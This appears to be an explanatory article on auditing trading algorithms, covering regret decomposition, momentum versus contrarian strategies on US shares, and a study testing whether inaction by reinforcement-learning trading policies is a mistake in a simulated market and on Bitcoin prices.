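Noise can also change the covariance. If the program that uses A on busy days instead chooses by coin toss on a random half of all days, its covariance falls from 1 to 0.5 while the bias term stays at 0.5. Regret falls from 1.5 to 1, so the noise cost is −0.5, this time entirely in the covariance.

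The covariance measures timing, meaning whether the program uses an option more when it is expensive or when it is cheap. The bias term measures whether the program uses the option too much or too little overall. Either term can contain systematic error, noise cost or both. Aldridge defines a policy as a deterministic rule, which leaves no choice noise to measure. To measure the noise cost, an auditor has to see the program's scores or rerun it on the same recorded inputs, as in the audits of decisions about people.

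Finance already had a similar formula for profits. *Where Do Alphas Come From?* (Lo, 2008) divides a portfolio's expected return into a static part, which comes from average holdings, and a part that comes from the covariance between holdings and returns. A positive covariance raises the expected return because the manager tends to hold more of an asset when it does well.

### Momentum and the sign of regret

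A momentum strategy buys what has recently risen. Aldridge uses it as the main example of a policy that needs the bias term, because its average position follows yesterday's average cost while the best position depends on today's. The two positions differ if the average cost changes from day to day. Aldridge adds that this bias disappears when successive costs are uncorrelated, but that does not follow. If every day has the same average cost, the average position is the same whether or not successive costs are correlated.

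The correlation affects the covariance instead. Suppose the position is α times yesterday's price change, ρ is the correlation between one day's change and the next, and σ² is the variance of the changes. Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, shows that:

Cov(today's change, position) = α · ρ · σ²

In US share prices from 2016 to 2025, ρ was slightly negative every year, so prices tended to reverse and the covariance for momentum was negative. If "cost" means the change in a share's price, position times cost is the trader's profit, so a negative covariance is a loss, even though the regret formula would count it in momentum's favour.

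A test in the same paper shows the reversal. Aldridge trained a small neural network to predict the next day's return from recent returns and volatility, and compared it with a momentum rule and the opposite, contrarian rule on 6.4 million daily records of individual shares. The Sharpe ratio in the table is return divided by its volatility.

| Policy | Sum of covariances | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
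| Neural network | 105 | 0.060 |
| Contrarian | 218 | 0.023 |
| Momentum | −218 | −0.023 |

Reading these covariances as regret makes the only losing strategy look best. The paper mostly interprets them instead as a sign of whether a strategy demands liquidity from other traders or supplies it, and notes that a successful quantitative fund buys as prices rise. Aldridge (2026), in *Optimizing Regret*, likewise finds that the steepest way to lower the covariance is to trade against price changes, while raising it leads to momentum trading. An auditor has to settle whether the numbers are costs or returns before calling a higher or lower covariance an improvement.

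Some published regret figures do not come from a strategy's decisions. For momentum in 2016, Aldridge reports a covariance sum of 3,755 over 252 days. This is 252 times the square of 3.86%, the daily standard deviation of returns, so it measures how volatile shares were that year. The sum describes a rule that reacts to a day's return before the day is over, and Aldridge acknowledges that nobody can trade on such a rule.

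### The corrected estimator

For policies whose average decision is not the best one, Aldridge adds an estimate of the bias to the covariances:

estimated regret = Σ estimated Cov(cₜ, zₜ) + Σ c̄ₜ · (z̄ₜ − ẑₜ)

Here z̄ₜ is the policy's average decision over many resampled sets of costs, and ẑₜ is a reference decision that the policy could have taken. Resampling requires knowing what the policy would have decided at costs that did not occur, so a log is enough only if the policy follows the same rule every day and the auditor can average over days instead.

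The choice of reference matters more than the name "corrected" suggests. The reference must be feasible, but the procedure does not ensure that it is the best fixed decision. If the fund's auditor chose venue B as the reference, the coin toss would have an estimated regret of −0.5 and would seem to save money.

When the averages come from the same record, the two sums add up to the policy's actual cost minus the cost of the reference decision. An auditor who wants only the total can calculate this difference directly, without the covariance. The covariance is useful for finding how much of the total comes from timing.

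### When holding still is a mistake

Trading costs money, so a good policy keeps its current position when signals are weak. A policy that has learned badly may also keep its position, and returns alone do not distinguish the two cases. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) devised a test to distinguish them and applied it to 50 policies trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method.

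The researchers built a simulated market in which a hidden signal predicts the next return and fades slowly. At each step the policy bets on a rise, bets on a fall or holds nothing, and it pays a cost whenever its position changes. In the main experiment it sees its position and a reading of the signal that contains as much noise as signal. It does not see earlier readings, which would help because the signal persists. Since the researchers wrote the market's rules, they could calculate a nearly optimal reference policy that uses the whole history.

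The audit examines the situations each trained policy reaches. It flags a situation if trading has a higher reference value than holding still but the policy holds still with a probability above 90%. A policy fails if the flagged situations account for more than 10% of the total advantage available from trading. Of the 50 policies, 49 failed.

Much of that advantage depends on information the policies never had. Zeng and colleagues therefore averaged the reference's action values over all histories that look the same to the policy, which left 38 failures.

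They then tested whether a single trade would help if the old policy made every later decision. For 99.3% of the missed advantage in those 38 policies, it would not. Suppose a trade costs 2 to enter, earns 6 while the signal lasts and costs 2 to exit. The trade gains 2 if the policy exits before the signal turns. If the policy stays in and loses 5 when the signal turns, the trade loses 1, so that policy does better by not trading.

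This does not make the policy good. The last stage of the audit used a different rule in place of the policy at every step, so later decisions also changed, and the results were much better.

Eleven of the 50 policies still failed when they observed the signal exactly. Their regret averaged 0.356 per step, compared with 0.030 for the other 39, so their inaction was a serious mistake.

### Hidden information and the remaining loss

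With the noisy signal, the policies lost an average of 0.293 per decision according to the reference's action values. This is the state-by-state loss from reinforcement learning theory, with the reference making all later decisions. Zeng and colleagues divide it into two parts, rounded here:

0.293 = 0.099 + 0.193

The first part of the loss arises because the policy must choose the same way in situations that its inputs don't distinguish. The second is the difference in value between the best choice given those inputs and the choice the policy makes.

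The 0.193 figure mixes systematic error with choice noise, because a policy that always does nothing in certain situations can lose as much as one that sometimes does nothing in any situation. The auditor would have to compare each policy with its own most probable action to separate the two.

The researchers checked their method by deliberately damaging good policies. When they hid information, the whole loss appeared in the first part, and when they forced a policy to hold still, it appeared in the second. They did not add random choices, so the check does not show how much of the 0.193 is noise. There can't be much noise in the flagged situations, because the policies held still there more than 90% of the time.

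A Kalman filter combines past readings into the best current estimate of the signal. Training policies with this estimate reduced the loss from 0.293 to 0.163. Giving policies the last eight raw readings reduced the number of failed policies from 49 to 38 but left the loss almost unchanged at 0.291, so the failure count alone would have overstated the benefit.

### Three replacement rules

Zeng and colleagues tested three deterministic rules that use only what the original policy can see.

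| The rule takes the action with the highest | Average gain per step | Policies improved |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value, averaged over situations the old policy reaches | 0.245 | 50 of 50 |
| Reference value, averaged over a common set of situations | 0.200 | 39 of 50 |
| Value if the old policy makes all later decisions | 0.024 | 50 of 50 |

The third rule, which the researchers call "incumbent-greedy", takes the action that their calculations rate highest, given how the old policy will behave afterwards. Despite its name, it is not the greedy version of the old policy. The trained policies had no such ratings, since their networks produced only action probabilities and one value for the situation as a whole. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of change policy improvement. It can reverse a ranking that the old policy had wrong, so the gain of 0.024 does not measure the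 loss from choice noise.

The gain is small because the rule values each action as if the old policy will make poor decisions afterward, which is also why most single trades failed the earlier test. The first rule assumes good decisions later and gains ten times as much. The second also assumes this but averages over situations that a particular policy may seldom reach, which may be why it failed to improve 11 of the 50 policies. An average gain of 0.200 does not guarantee that a particular policy will improve, so an operator should test a replacement on each one.

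### Historical prices

All of these results come from the simulated market. Zeng and colleagues also trained 50 policies on minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2021 to 2023 and replayed later prices to test a simple change. When a policy was almost certain to hold still even though buy orders strongly outweighed sell orders, or the reverse, the change made it take a position on the heavier side and keep it for an hour. They chose the settings on 2024 data and kept them fixed for 2025.

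In 2025 the change raised the daily result by 135 basis points (1.35%) on average and helped 46 of the 50 policies. Trading costs fell by 139 basis points, while earnings before costs fell by about 4. The change was meant to correct inaction, but it helped because the policies traded less. The improvement may depend on the one-hour holding period. The comparison does not show that the modified policies earned more than zero, which is what a program that never traded would have earned.

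The replay was not a full audit, which requires the true value of every action and therefore a market whose rules are known. No one placed real orders in the replay or in Aldridge's tests on historical share prices. In those tests, a contrarian strategy beat momentum in seven of ten years before trading costs. Both strategies trade every day, so the costs could easily change the result.
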